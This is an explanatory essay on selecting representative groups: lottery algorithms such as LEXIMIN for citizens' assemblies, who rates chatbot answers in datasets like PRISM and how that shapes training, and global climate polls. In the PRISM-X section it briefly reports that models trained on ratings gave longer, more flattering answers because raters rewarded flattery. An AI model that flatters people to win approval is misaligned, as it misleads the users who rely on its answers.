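Quotas usually allow a narrow range. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

Suppose a town has equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, and 8 graduates and 2 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 4. A plain lottery gives each volunteer a 40 percent chance of serving, but it selects no non-graduates one time in three and produces an even split only 13 percent of the time. If a quota requires two members from each group, the split is always even, but each graduate has a 25 percent chance of serving and each non-graduate is certain to serve.

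Adding quotas can make the chances of selection more unequal. Suppose 6 of the graduates are men and 2 are women, there is one non-graduate of each sex, and the panel must also have two men and two women. Both non-graduates still serve, which leaves one seat for a graduate man and one for a graduate woman. Each graduate man now has a 17 percent chance of selection, and each graduate woman has a 50 percent chance.

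Supporters of sortition value equal chances of selection because they give everyone the same opportunity to take part in the decision. But when a pool of volunteers is as lopsided as Climate Assembly UK's, no lottery can both meet the quotas and give every volunteer the same chance. Organisers can still aim for chances as equal as the quotas allow.

### LEXIMIN

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm called LEXIMIN to do this. It picks the lottery over panels meeting the quotas in which the volunteer least likely to serve has the highest possible chance. If several lotteries tie, it picks the one that does best for the second least likely volunteer, and so on.

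A panel of two drawn from the same ten volunteers might now need one graduate and one non-graduate, and one man and one woman. A simple method might start with the group that has the fewest volunteers. It would choose one of the two non-graduates at random and then add a graduate of the opposite sex.

| | Volunteers | Chance each, scarcest group first | Chance each, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate men | 6 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
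| Graduate women | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Non-graduate men | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Non-graduate women | 1 | 50% | 75% |

LEXIMIN picks a graduate man and the non-graduate woman three times in four, and a graduate woman and the non-graduate man the rest of the time. No lottery can give the least likely volunteer a better chance, because exactly one graduate serves. The eight graduates' chances therefore add up to 1, and the lowest can't be above one in eight.

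A real pool has far too many possible panels to list. Procaccia writes that there are more ways to choose 110 people from 1,727 than there would be atoms if every atom in the universe were replaced by another universe. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery over those. It then searches for the new panel that would improve fairness most, adds it, and recalculates, repeating this until no new panel would help. The lottery is then provably the fairest possible, and the computer draws one panel from it. For the largest pool in the 2021 paper, the calculation took 67 minutes on a laptop.

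The organisers can also hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped turn the result into a list of 1,000 panels, and lottery machines drew the three digits of the winning number. Each volunteer could count how many of the 1,000 panels they were on.

### The comparison with the earlier method

The Sortition Foundation had selected the members of Climate Assembly UK with an older, "greedy" algorithm. It added volunteers one at a time, chosen at random from a group the panel still needed, and started again if it could not complete the panel. Flanigan and colleagues compared this algorithm with LEXIMIN on ten real pools from six organisations in Europe and North America. The table shows four of these pools. The first has the same numbers of volunteers and seats as Climate Assembly UK, and Procaccia reports the same results for that assembly.

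| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, greedy method | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

The greedy figures are upper limits because they come from running the method 10,000 times and counting how often each person was chosen. In the typical pool, the greedy method gave 46 percent of volunteers a lower chance of selection than LEXIMIN gave anyone. LEXIMIN made little difference in the pool of 70, where the quotas ruled out only a modest share of panels.

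The people whom the greedy method almost never chose had several traits that were too common in the pool. They could not have made up for this by volunteering more often. In the typical pool, their chance of being chosen was less than a hundredth of the average, so they would have needed to volunteer at more than a hundred times the average rate, which is impossible when that rate is between 2 and 5 percent.

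Fairer chances of selection did not make the panels noticeably more representative. Both methods meet the same quotas, but quotas, like raking, don't guarantee the right share of combinations such as young women. When used on the pool of 1,727, the two methods represented such combinations about equally accurately.

### Correcting for who volunteers

LEXIMIN makes chances as equal as possible among volunteers. The 2020 paper by Flanigan and colleagues aims instead at equal chances for everyone in the population. Let qᵢ be the probability that person i joins the pool if invited. If every person is equally likely to get a letter, their overall chances are equal when the organisers select volunteers in proportion to 1/qᵢ. For a panel of k members,

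chance of selection from the pool = k · (1/qᵢ) / Σ (1/qⱼ)

where the sum covers everyone in the pool.

Suppose the 8 graduates and 2 non-graduates volunteered after letters went to 50 people of each kind, so that q is 16 percent for graduates and 4 percent for non-graduates. For the panel of four, the formula gives each graduate volunteer a 25 percent chance and makes each non-graduate volunteer certain to serve, as the quota did. An invited graduate's overall chance is 16 percent of 25 percent, or 4 percent, the same as an invited non-graduate's, so the quota is fair to the people invited even though it looked unfair among the volunteers.

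The two kinds of fairness can conflict. Suppose the organisers of the panel of two had invited 25 people of each of the four kinds. The formula would then give chances of 8.3, 25, 50 and 50 percent, the same as the method that LEXIMIN improved on. LEXIMIN would put a graduate man on three panels in four because graduate men volunteer so often, whereas a panel of two with equal overall chances would include one only half the time.

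Nobody can observe qᵢ, so Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing Climate Assembly UK's volunteers with 1,915 people from the European Social Survey, a general population survey. In their model everyone starts with the same chance of volunteering, 8.8 percent, and each trait multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. People who were highly educated, older or living in a town had higher estimated rates. The lowest estimate for anyone in the pool was 0.78 percent.

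They tested the method on a simulated population of 60 million, treating these estimates as the true chances, so the test can't show whether the estimates are right. Everyone's overall probability of serving was close to the ideal of 110 in 60 million. Under the greedy method, it ranged from less than half to 1.3 times the ideal.

The method also assumes that everybody's qᵢ is above zero. Flanigan and colleagues accept that someone who would never volunteer can't be guaranteed any chance of being selected. Someone who would always accept an invitation still gets at least roughly the ideal chance, whatever the model estimates for them. As with weighting, the panel will reflect the views of people who don't volunteer only if similar people who do volunteer share those views.

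### How well a random panel serves everyone

Even a perfect lottery over the whole population can produce an unrepresentative panel by chance. Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?*, treat differences between people as distances, and measure how poorly a panel represents someone by the distance to their q-th closest panel member. If q = 1, a person needs only one member like them, but if q is more than half the panel's size, they need a majority, which is reasonable if the panel votes.

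They then divide the population's total cost under the best possible panel by its expected cost under a random one. A score of 1 would be perfect. When q is above k/2, they prove that a random panel's score is at least

½ · (k − q + 1)/k

For a panel of 100 and q = 60, the guaranteed score is 0.205, so a random panel is at most about five times as bad as the best one. In experiments with two demographic datasets, random panels scored above 0.55 in this range.

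When q is half the panel or less, there is no such guarantee. Suppose the population is split into two equal, distant camps, the panel has four members, and each person wants at least one member from their own camp. A panel with two from each camp gives everyone a member close to them. But one random draw in eight takes all four members from the same camp, leaving the other camp far from every member. This makes the expected distance large for a random panel, and its score is practically zero. A quota for each camp would prevent this, if the organisers knew the camps existed.

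Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, examine the panel's decision itself. They place people and options in the same space, and treat an option as worse the greater its total distance from everyone. The panel picks the option closest to its own members. The distortion is the expected total distance from the whole population to that choice, divided by the total distance from the population to its best option.

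In one example, ten people have three options, with total costs of 101, 39 and 49. A random panel of two picks the worst option 38 percent of the time, and the distortion is 1.66. For any lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of selection, the distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n, where k is the size of the panel and n is the size of the population. Choosing the panel without any randomness can push the distortion close to 5.

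Larger panels do much better. To bring the distortion down to 1 + ε when there are m options, a uniformly random panel needs a number of members that grows in proportion to

ln(m/ε) / ε²

The population's size doesn't matter, just as it doesn't for the sample sizes needed to predict election winners. Caragiannis and colleagues also show that a single unlucky panel can still make a disastrous choice. They limit that danger with a version of the algorithm in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024). It gives everyone an equal chance of selection while roughly guaranteeing every large enough group of similar people its share of seats.

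All these results assume that the organisers draw from the whole population and that everyone drawn agrees to serve. If only 3 percent of people would accept, the guarantees of a plain lottery apply only to those 3 percent.

### Replacing members who drop out

Some members drop out after selection, and they too may differ from those who stay. Climate Assembly UK prepared for this by giving five of its 110 places to people from very small groups or groups more likely to leave, such as residents of Northern Ireland. It matched the other 105 members to the population. It also kept the remaining volunteers on a reserve list and replaced anyone who withdrew before the first weekend with the closest available match.

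Last-minute dropouts are harder to handle because organisers must choose the replacements before they know who will leave. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a prediction problem. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), the method uses an estimate of each person's chance of dropping out, assumes that people drop out independently, and looks for the best set of alternates.

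For example, if a panel has 20 graduates who each have a 5 percent chance of leaving and 20 non-graduates who each have a 20 percent chance, the organisers should expect to lose one graduate and four non-graduates. Five alternates who mirrored the panel would include only two or three non-graduates, so the final panel would probably have too few non-graduates. It would be better to choose one graduate and four non-graduates as alternates, though the pool may not contain four more non-graduates.

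### Should a panel match the public's attitudes?

Like the sample in the car-park vote, a panel can match the public's demographics but not its views, because if the volunteers from a demographic group lean one way politically, the panel members chosen from them tend to lean that way too. *Are local Climate Assemblies politically representative of the macro-public they represent* found that one local assembly had significantly fewer Conservative voters than it needed to be politically balanced. For three later climate panels, Conservative voters were less likely to volunteer than supporters of left-leaning parties.

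Climate Assembly UK's quota on concern was meant to prevent this. Suppose 70 percent of very concerned people support a proposal, compared with 25 percent of everyone else. The proposal has 48 percent support in the population but 55 percent among the volunteers, so a panel with the volunteers' attitudes would probably approve one the public rejects. A quota on concern brings the panel's support back to 48 percent if volunteers are as likely to support the proposal as other people at the same level of concern. *Evaluation of CAUK* found the members broadly representative of public attitudes to climate change before the assembly began. Scotland's Climate Assembly, which met in 2020 and 2021, also took climate attitudes into account, according to the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*.

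But a quota can't supply people who never volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues found only four volunteers who were not at all concerned about climate change, when proportional representation called for six or seven on the panel, so they left attitudes out of their main analysis. When they included attitudes in a simulation of 1,000 pools, 754 had fewer unconcerned volunteers than the quota's minimum of six. To make the chances of selection nearly equal with attitudes included, they simulated invitations to 600,000 people, ten times as many as the real letters reached.

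The organisers in 2020 worked around the shortage by counting people who were "not very" and "not at all" concerned as one group, which had three more seats than its share of the population. Of the 110 people selected, 16 were not very concerned, compared with a proportional share of about 10. But only 3 were not at all concerned, so the strongest sceptics had about half their proportional share of 5 or 6 seats.

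Those who did volunteer may also have been unusual. A person who is not worried about climate change but gives up several weekends to discuss it may not resemble the many others who threw the letter away. People with the same level of concern can also disagree about flying or nuclear power, so balancing a panel on concern does not balance it on the policies it will vote on. There may be no reliable figures for how the population views those policies.

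Attitudes are also easier to fake than age or address. Very concerned volunteers had about a 5 percent chance of selection. If the organisers needed three unconcerned members and had four to choose from, a very concerned person who falsely joined that group as a fifth would have raised their own chance to about 60 percent. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, show that LEXIMIN can be highly vulnerable to such misreporting. A rule that minimises the highest chance of selection anyone has is much more robust, but it can be very unfair to other volunteers. They propose a compromise called Goldilocks.

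Even if the assembly matched the public's attitudes to climate change at the start, its members' attitudes then shifted. In surveys published by Involve, the charity that ran the assembly's weekends, the share of members who were very concerned rose from 46 to 57 percent during the process and reached 72 percent a year after it ended. Supporters of citizens' assemblies would expect opinions to change, because they want to know what the public would think if everyone could hear the evidence and discuss it. On that view, the attitude quota gives the discussion a fair starting point. But the shift makes the final votes poor evidence of what the public thought in 2020. UKERC's *Climate change, net zero and the many assemblies of citizens* objects to the official report's phrase "the views of the UK Public", arguing that the assembly was only one way of representing the public, formed for particular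 purposes.

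## The PRISM dataset and whose ratings train language models

Chatbot developers also rely on a small group of people to judge on behalf of a larger one. These people, called raters, compare or score answers from a language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies. The developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the ones raters preferred. The raters whose judgments are used in training make up the rater pool.

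### How ratings become votes

In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same message and picks one. The developer fits a second model that gives every answer a score, s, so that the scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. A standard formula for this is

chance that a rater picks answer y over answer z = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(y) − s(z)))

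If 60 percent of raters pick y, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, with y higher. If 40 percent do, the scores differ by the same amount, with z higher. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model to the raters' choices without first fitting scores.

Either way, training is in effect a vote, because it combines the raters' choices and follows the majority. Suppose 40 percent of the public prefer blunt answers to tactful ones, but 60 percent of raters do. Training will make the model blunter, and collecting more comparisons from the same pool of raters won't fix this. A rater who makes 500 comparisons also has ten times the influence of one who makes 50, unless the developer corrects for it.

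Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that most developers depend heavily on this kind of training, with little transparency. Unless a company says who its raters were, outsiders can't compare them with the people who use its chatbot.

### Who rated the answers in PRISM

PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, is unusual in recording who the raters were. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) collected the ratings in late 2023 from 1,500 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. The raters were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

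Raters first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the rater's opening message. The rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. The dataset has 68,371 scored answers.

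The researchers recruited 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matching both samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, although some skew remained. Most Prolific workers outside those two countries live in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas meant to give each world region similar numbers. Raters were still spread unevenly within regions, and 94 percent of those from the Middle East were from Israel. Nearly all the text is in English, and the raters were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The quotas also could not correct for the exclusion of people who had never joined Prolific.

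PRISM's raters also chose what to ask, so a skewed pool changes the questions as well as the ratings. Older raters talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and women talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. A pool with few older people would therefore supply fewer comparisons on elections and travel.

### Letting some raters choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used the British and American samples to test how much the choice of raters matters. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random and used each group's average ratings to choose one of the 21 models for everybody. They measured how highly the whole sample, and various parts of it, had rated that model. They repeated this with groups of 100 drawn only from men, only from white people or only from people aged 45 and over.

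Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less on average. In the American sample, groups of men chose worse for the sample as a whole than mixed groups of the same size. Compared with mixed groups, groups of white people chose better for the sample as a whole but worse for people who were not white.

A simple example shows how this seemingly contradictory result can happen. Suppose a majority, 75 percent of the population, rates model X at 70 and model Y at 66, while the minority rates X at 50 and Y at 60. X has the higher overall average, 65 compared with 64.5. A group drawn only from the majority will nearly always choose X. A mixed group rates the two models almost equally and will often choose Y, which lowers the overall average by half a point but raises the minority's rating by 10 points. An organiser who looked only at the average would conclude that leaving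 out the minority had improved the decision.

When raters saw four answers, even the most popular model came first only 45 percent of the time, so a perfectly representative panel would still have to impose a model that most people would not have picked.

In the experiment, a few hundred Prolific workers stand in for the whole population. The results show what happens when the people who choose differ from that sample, but they can't show how much the sample differs from the country's population.

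Later evidence suggests that raters have a good deal in common. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original raters returned in 2025 to judge four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual. The other two had no training on PRISM, but one received a written description of the user.

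| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, adjusted for each rater | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Original model with a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings, and adjusting for individuals added little. Both trained models gave longer and more flattering answers than the original, and raters tended to reward length and flattery. If most of what a model learns from ratings is common to all raters, changing the mix of raters may not change the model much. But the judges had supplied some of the pooled ratings themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people outside the pool would have been as satisfied.

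### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Developers can also ask the public for rules instead of ratings. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, replaces some human comparisons with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers according to a list of written principles, the "constitution". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which members of the public wrote the principles.

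A survey company, PureSpectrum, supplied 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching on race. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI by asking whether they had read news articles about it or discussed it with family and friends. A pilot without this screen had produced poor data. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample too much, since a poll in March 2023 had found that 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

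That figure is less reassuring than they suggest. If only 58 percent of adults could have passed the screen, the other 42 percent had no chance of taking part, and we can't be sure that weighting by age or income would represent their views. Under Manski's worst-case bounds, a rule with 90 percent support in the sample could have from 52 to 94 percent support among all adults. People who have never heard of chatbots may have few opinions about how chatbots should behave, but a chatbot may still affect them, for instance if an employer uses one to sort job applications.

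Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could add their own after voting on at least 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose two thirds of the participants are in the first group. A statement supported by everyone in that group and 70 percent of the second has 90 percent support overall but scores only 0.70. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second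 statement would be included, even though the first has more support overall.

The score doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so overrepresenting one makes no difference as long as the software finds the same two groups. This rule therefore resists some kinds of skew that would distort a majority vote, but it doesn't help if a third group is missing altogether, as people unfamiliar with AI might be.

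The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would have as many separate ideas as Anthropic's existing one. After they merged similar statements, it had 75 clauses. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample does not represent the world, and they trained the model as an experiment. If a company used this constitution for a product sold worldwide, the adults of one country would be setting the rules for users everywhere, even if the sample matched the American census more closely.

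### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (February 2026), Sana, Wu and Wells applied the method of citizens' assemblies to a rater pool. From the 1,394 PRISM raters who had supplied usable comparisons, they drew a panel of 145 using LEXIMIN, the lottery that makes volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. The quotas matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. No larger panel could meet all the quotas.

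They trained one copy of Llama, a language model published by Meta, on the panel's choices alone. They trained another on the choices of all 1,394 raters, weighting each rater by their chance of being picked in the same lottery. For comparison, they trained a third copy on the whole pool without weights and a fourth on PRISM's census-matched American sample, and gave a fifth copy no preference training.

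The test measured how well each model followed the public's constitution. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 clauses. All five models answered the 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each question five times by how well they followed the clause. The table gives the results for the largest version of Llama in the study, which has eight billion parameters. The last column is the average Borda score, with four points for first place and none for last. The number of passes is how many times the training went through the data, calculated from the number of training steps.

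| Trained on | Raters | Pairs of answers | Passes | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 145 | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Whole pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The panel's model beat the unweighted model in 61.8 percent of comparisons, and the weighted model did so in 52.0 percent. Sana and colleagues conclude that making the raters demographically representative brings a model closer to the values of a representative public.

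### Does representativeness explain the result?

The study's own mathematics makes this hard to accept for most of the panel's lead. Let Lᵢ be rater i's average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that rater's choices, and let πᵢ be the rater's inclusion probability. Training on a panel of k people minimises the average of Lᵢ over its members. Averaged over all the panels that the lottery could have drawn, this is

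expected loss of a panel = (1/k) · Σ πᵢLᵢ

where the sum covers the whole pool. This is exactly the quantity that weighted training minimises. The weighted pool also meets the same quotas, because every possible panel meets them. The two methods are therefore equally representative in this sense, yet one beat the unweighted model by a wide margin and the other barely did.

Something other than demographic balance must explain the difference. One possibility is luck. The researchers drew only one panel, and those 145 people may have had tastes that suited the constitution unusually well. The 95 percent confidence interval for the panel's win rate, 60.2 to 63.4 percent, covers variation between questions but not between panels. Another 145 people who met the same quotas might have done better or worse.

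Repetition is another possible explanation. Each model had the same number of training steps, so training went through the panel's few pairs about 20 times and the whole pool's only twice. Among the models with preference training, those trained more times on the same pairs scored higher. Sana and colleagues noticed that the models trained on smaller datasets had changed more, so they retrained those models with fewer steps until the amount of change was about equal. The order of the models stayed the same and the gaps between their scores shrank a little. But by my calculation, the retraining still went through the panel's pairs about 12 times, so it didn't remove the difference in repetition.

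A better test would be to train a model on 145 raters picked at random without quotas, for the same number of steps, and repeat this with many random groups and many panels. If the models trained on panels did better on average, the quotas would explain the difference. The comparison of five models did not include this test.

The panel was also less American than the quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's American studies, and 27 came from the British ones. A married Protestant graduate in Leeds can fill the same quota place as one in Ohio, but their views on free speech or guns may differ. The model from PRISM's American sample lost to the panel's in 57.6 percent of comparisons, though it should have had an advantage if resembling the American public made a model do well.

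Even the weighted model's small lead is hard to interpret. Weighted training gave each rater an equal say before applying the weights, whereas unweighted training counted every pair of answers equally, so some of the improvement may come from that change and not from the demographic correction. The longer answer also won 53.7 percent of all comparisons, so a slight difference in length could have contributed to a result of 52 percent.

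### A language model as the judge

The test also depends on GPT-5.2's reading of the constitution, since no member of the public compared the models. When GPT-5.2 ranked the same answers repeatedly, its rankings largely agreed, but that shows only that it was consistent.

PRISM-X gives some idea of how far to trust such a judge. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, stand in for each participant, using that person's demographics and stated values. Its overall scores for the models, based on the real conversations, correlated at 0.99 with people's own. But it reversed the top two models, which were close together, and identified an individual's favourite only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

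GPT-5.2 is a newer model and had a different task, so these figures may not apply to it. They suggest that a language model can detect a large difference in what people prefer on average, but not necessarily one as small as 52 to 48. The panel's larger lead is probably real, meaning that most people who read the answers alongside the constitution would agree, but its cause remains unclear.

### Ratings without a settled preference

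Quotas and weights correct who gives the ratings, on the assumption that each rating expresses a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people also answer questions they have no opinion on, and call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) looked for non-attitudes in PRISM by finding raters who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once.

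Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these, the message, the answer and the model were identical. One rater greeted a chatbot with "Hello", got a polite reply offering help, and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. In another 14, they think the rater formed a preference on the spot and weighed different considerations each time. For example, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

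In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, inconsistent raters scored requests as about 13 points less harmful on average than consistent raters did. Purely random answers would mostly cancel out, as coin-toss votes do in a large election, but these ratings leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests.

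Demographic weighting would not have corrected this, because the raters' demographics and political views hardly predicted who was inconsistent. It is less clear whether the inconsistent raters should be removed. Some may have more permissive views, and removing them would create a new skew. The link could also be partly an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better models.

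People's general wishes seem more stable than their individual ratings. In 2025, returning PRISM raters reread what they had written two years earlier about how a chatbot should behave, and 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Almost a fifth of them had never used a language model when they wrote it. But when the same people scored and ranked four models after a conversation, the model they scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 69 percent of the time.

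A stable wish may also be too vague to show which of two answers people would choose. Truthfulness was the most common request in PRISM, made by 49 percent of raters, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that these raters meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the chatbot to include unpopular views.

### Answers written by machines

A rater may also use a language model to do the work, or may be a program rather than a person. The PRISM researchers asked participants not to use language models and warned that they would not pay those who did, but had no technical way to prevent it. One of the researchers later read 100 pieces of text from the dataset and judged that people had written all of them.

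Even if a reader could recognise every machine-written text, finding none in 100 is compatible with a true share of up to about 3 percent. Automatic detectors are not a reliable substitute for a reader. The one used on PRISM rated a comment 88 percent likely to be machine-written, though the researchers thought it was plainly human. Neither method can check slider scores, which contain no text.

Even a few percent of machine answers could matter in a close vote. If 52 percent of real participants prefer one of two options, that option loses its majority once just under 4 percent of all answers come from programs that choose the other. Machine answers could well favor the same option as each other. In PRISM-X, the simulated participants were much more alike than the real ones, and the position of an answer on the screen influenced them more.

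Quotas might even make the problem worse, because LEXIMIN is vulnerable to false claims and a program can enter any age, religion or level of education, including those the pool lacks. To keep such entries out, organisers would have to verify that each participant is a real person with the characteristics they claim, which is much harder on an anonymous website than at an in-person assembly.

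## The Peoples' Climate Vote and the Global Assembly

PRISM's raters lived in 38 countries, but nearly all wrote in English and all had joined the same website. A vote on behalf of all humanity would have to reach many more kinds of people, and there is no register of everyone alive to draw them from. Two projects on climate change have tried to reach people around the world without one. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published an opinion poll called the Peoples' Climate Vote in 2021 and a second edition in 2024. The Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly run by civil society groups in 2021, had 100 members from around the world.

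### Two ways to poll the world

In late 2020, people playing Angry Birds and other mobile games saw an invitation to the Peoples' Climate Vote, a poll on climate change, in place of an advertisement. The advertising network sent 30.7 million of these invitations, according to *Peoples' Climate Vote Results* (Flynn, Yamasumi and colleagues, 2021). For the second edition, the polling firm GeoPoll dialled random mobile numbers, with quotas for age, gender and education, according to UNDP's *How the Vote Works*. *Peoples' Climate Vote 2024* (Flynn, Tovar Jardon and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

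| | 2021 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | October to December 2020 | September 2023 to May 2024 |
| Recruitment | Advertisements in nearly 4,000 mobile apps | Calls to random mobile numbers |
| Countries | 50 | 77 |
| Languages | 17 | 87 |
| Respondents | 1.22 million | Over 73,000 |
| Share of world population in those countries | 56% (of people over 14) | 87% |
| Response rate | 4.6% | 6.8% |
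| Adjustment | Weights for age, gender and education | Quotas for the same three, then weights |

The 2021 survey's advertisements reached only people who played the games that carried them, and those players chose whether to answer. Flynn and colleagues still call the sample random because the network placed the advertisements at random. About 45 percent of the respondents were under 18, and older people and people with little schooling were the hardest to find. A team at Oxford University weighted the answers to match each country's mix of age, gender and education, and published national estimates for 37 countries. It published results only for certain groups, such as under-18s, in ten other countries, and no separate results for Benin, Djibouti and Fiji.

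Weighting by education can't have made up for the choice of languages. The poll covered India, Pakistan and Indonesia but was not available in Hindi, Urdu or Indonesian, so most people who answered there presumably read English. An Indian who left school at 11 and can take a poll in English is probably unlike most Indians who left school at 11, but in the weighted results the first stands in for the others. This also affects the global figures, because Flynn and colleagues weighted countries by population, and these three have roughly two fifths of the people covered.

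There is also some evidence that interest in the subject influenced who took part. Only 35 percent of respondents answered all the later policy questions, and those who continued were somewhat more likely to have called climate change an emergency. Flynn and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would lower support for the policies by no more than one to three points. They could estimate this because the people who dropped out had already answered the first question, but they had no answers from the 95 percent who ignored the invitation.

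The telephone poll had a better sampling frame, since anyone with a mobile phone in the 77 countries could have received a call. But its response rate was 6.8 percent, so it depended almost as heavily on who was willing to talk. The published margins of error, about 2 points per country in 2021 and up to 3 in 2024, don't include this kind of skew. Even 3 points seems too low, because the 2024 poll averaged about 950 interviews per country, and a simple random sample of that size has a margin of 3.2 points on an evenly split question, before any allowance for weighting.

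The participation ratio gives a rough idea of which results could hold despite a skew in who answered. If a share s of the answers favours something, but supporters answered at more than s/(1 − s) times the rate of everyone else, then fewer than half the population favour it.

| Result | Share of answers | Ratio at which the majority disappears |
|---|---|---|
| More worried about climate change than last year (2024) | 53% | 1.13 |
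| Climate change is a global emergency (2021) | 64% | 1.78 |
| Country should move quickly away from fossil fuels (2024) | 72% | 2.57 |
| Country should strengthen its climate commitments (2024) | 80% | 4 |

Very concerned people volunteered for Climate Assembly UK at about 1.9 times the rate of others, and the same ratio in this poll would overturn the first two majorities. The ratio was probably smaller for the poll, because answering it took a few minutes and the assembly took six weekends. The majority for stronger commitments probably holds unless the skew was extreme, but the majority who were more worried could easily be a result of the skew.

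### Comparing the two editions

The Peoples' Climate Vote found that 64 percent of people saw climate change as an emergency in 2021, and that 80 percent wanted their country to do more about it in 2024. Because these figures answer different questions, the 16-point difference does not show that concern about the climate rose. UNDP also warns, in *80 percent of people globally want stronger climate action by governments*, that the two editions' questions and responses are not comparable because the polling method changed.

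The results for the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, show how misleading it could be to compare the two surveys. In 2021, 58 percent of people there called climate change an emergency, compared with 72 percent in high-income countries. In 2024, 89 percent wanted stronger commitments, compared with 76 percent in the G20 group of large economies. People in poor countries may have become more concerned, or they may have wanted action all along without calling the problem an emergency. The telephone survey may also have reached poorer people who don't play smartphone games, in languages they speak. The 2021 figure came from only 15,213 people in seven countries. To tell these explanations apart, UNDP could have repeated the old question over the telephone and run both methods at once in a few countries.

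Comparisons within one edition are safer because everyone answered the same question through the same channel, but they can still be wrong if the skew differs between countries. A few patterns appear in both editions despite their different questions and methods, so they are less likely to be a product of either edition's design. In 2021, the share of high-income respondents who saw climate change as an emergency was highest in Italy and the United Kingdom and lowest in the United States. In 2024, among 20 of the countries with the highest greenhouse gas emissions, support for stronger climate commitments ranged from 66 percent in the United States and Russia to 93 percent in Italy. In both editions, the share of women giving these answers was more than 10 points higher than the share of men in Australia, Canada and the United States.

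### A hundred places, one person from each

The Global Assembly took much more of people's time, 68 hours over 11 weeks. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. In July 2021 an algorithm drew 100 points on the world map, favouring densely populated areas but capping the number in the largest countries. A local organisation near each point, the community host, was supposed to find four to six people willing to take part. From the resulting 675 candidates, a second lottery chose one per place, under quotas for gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

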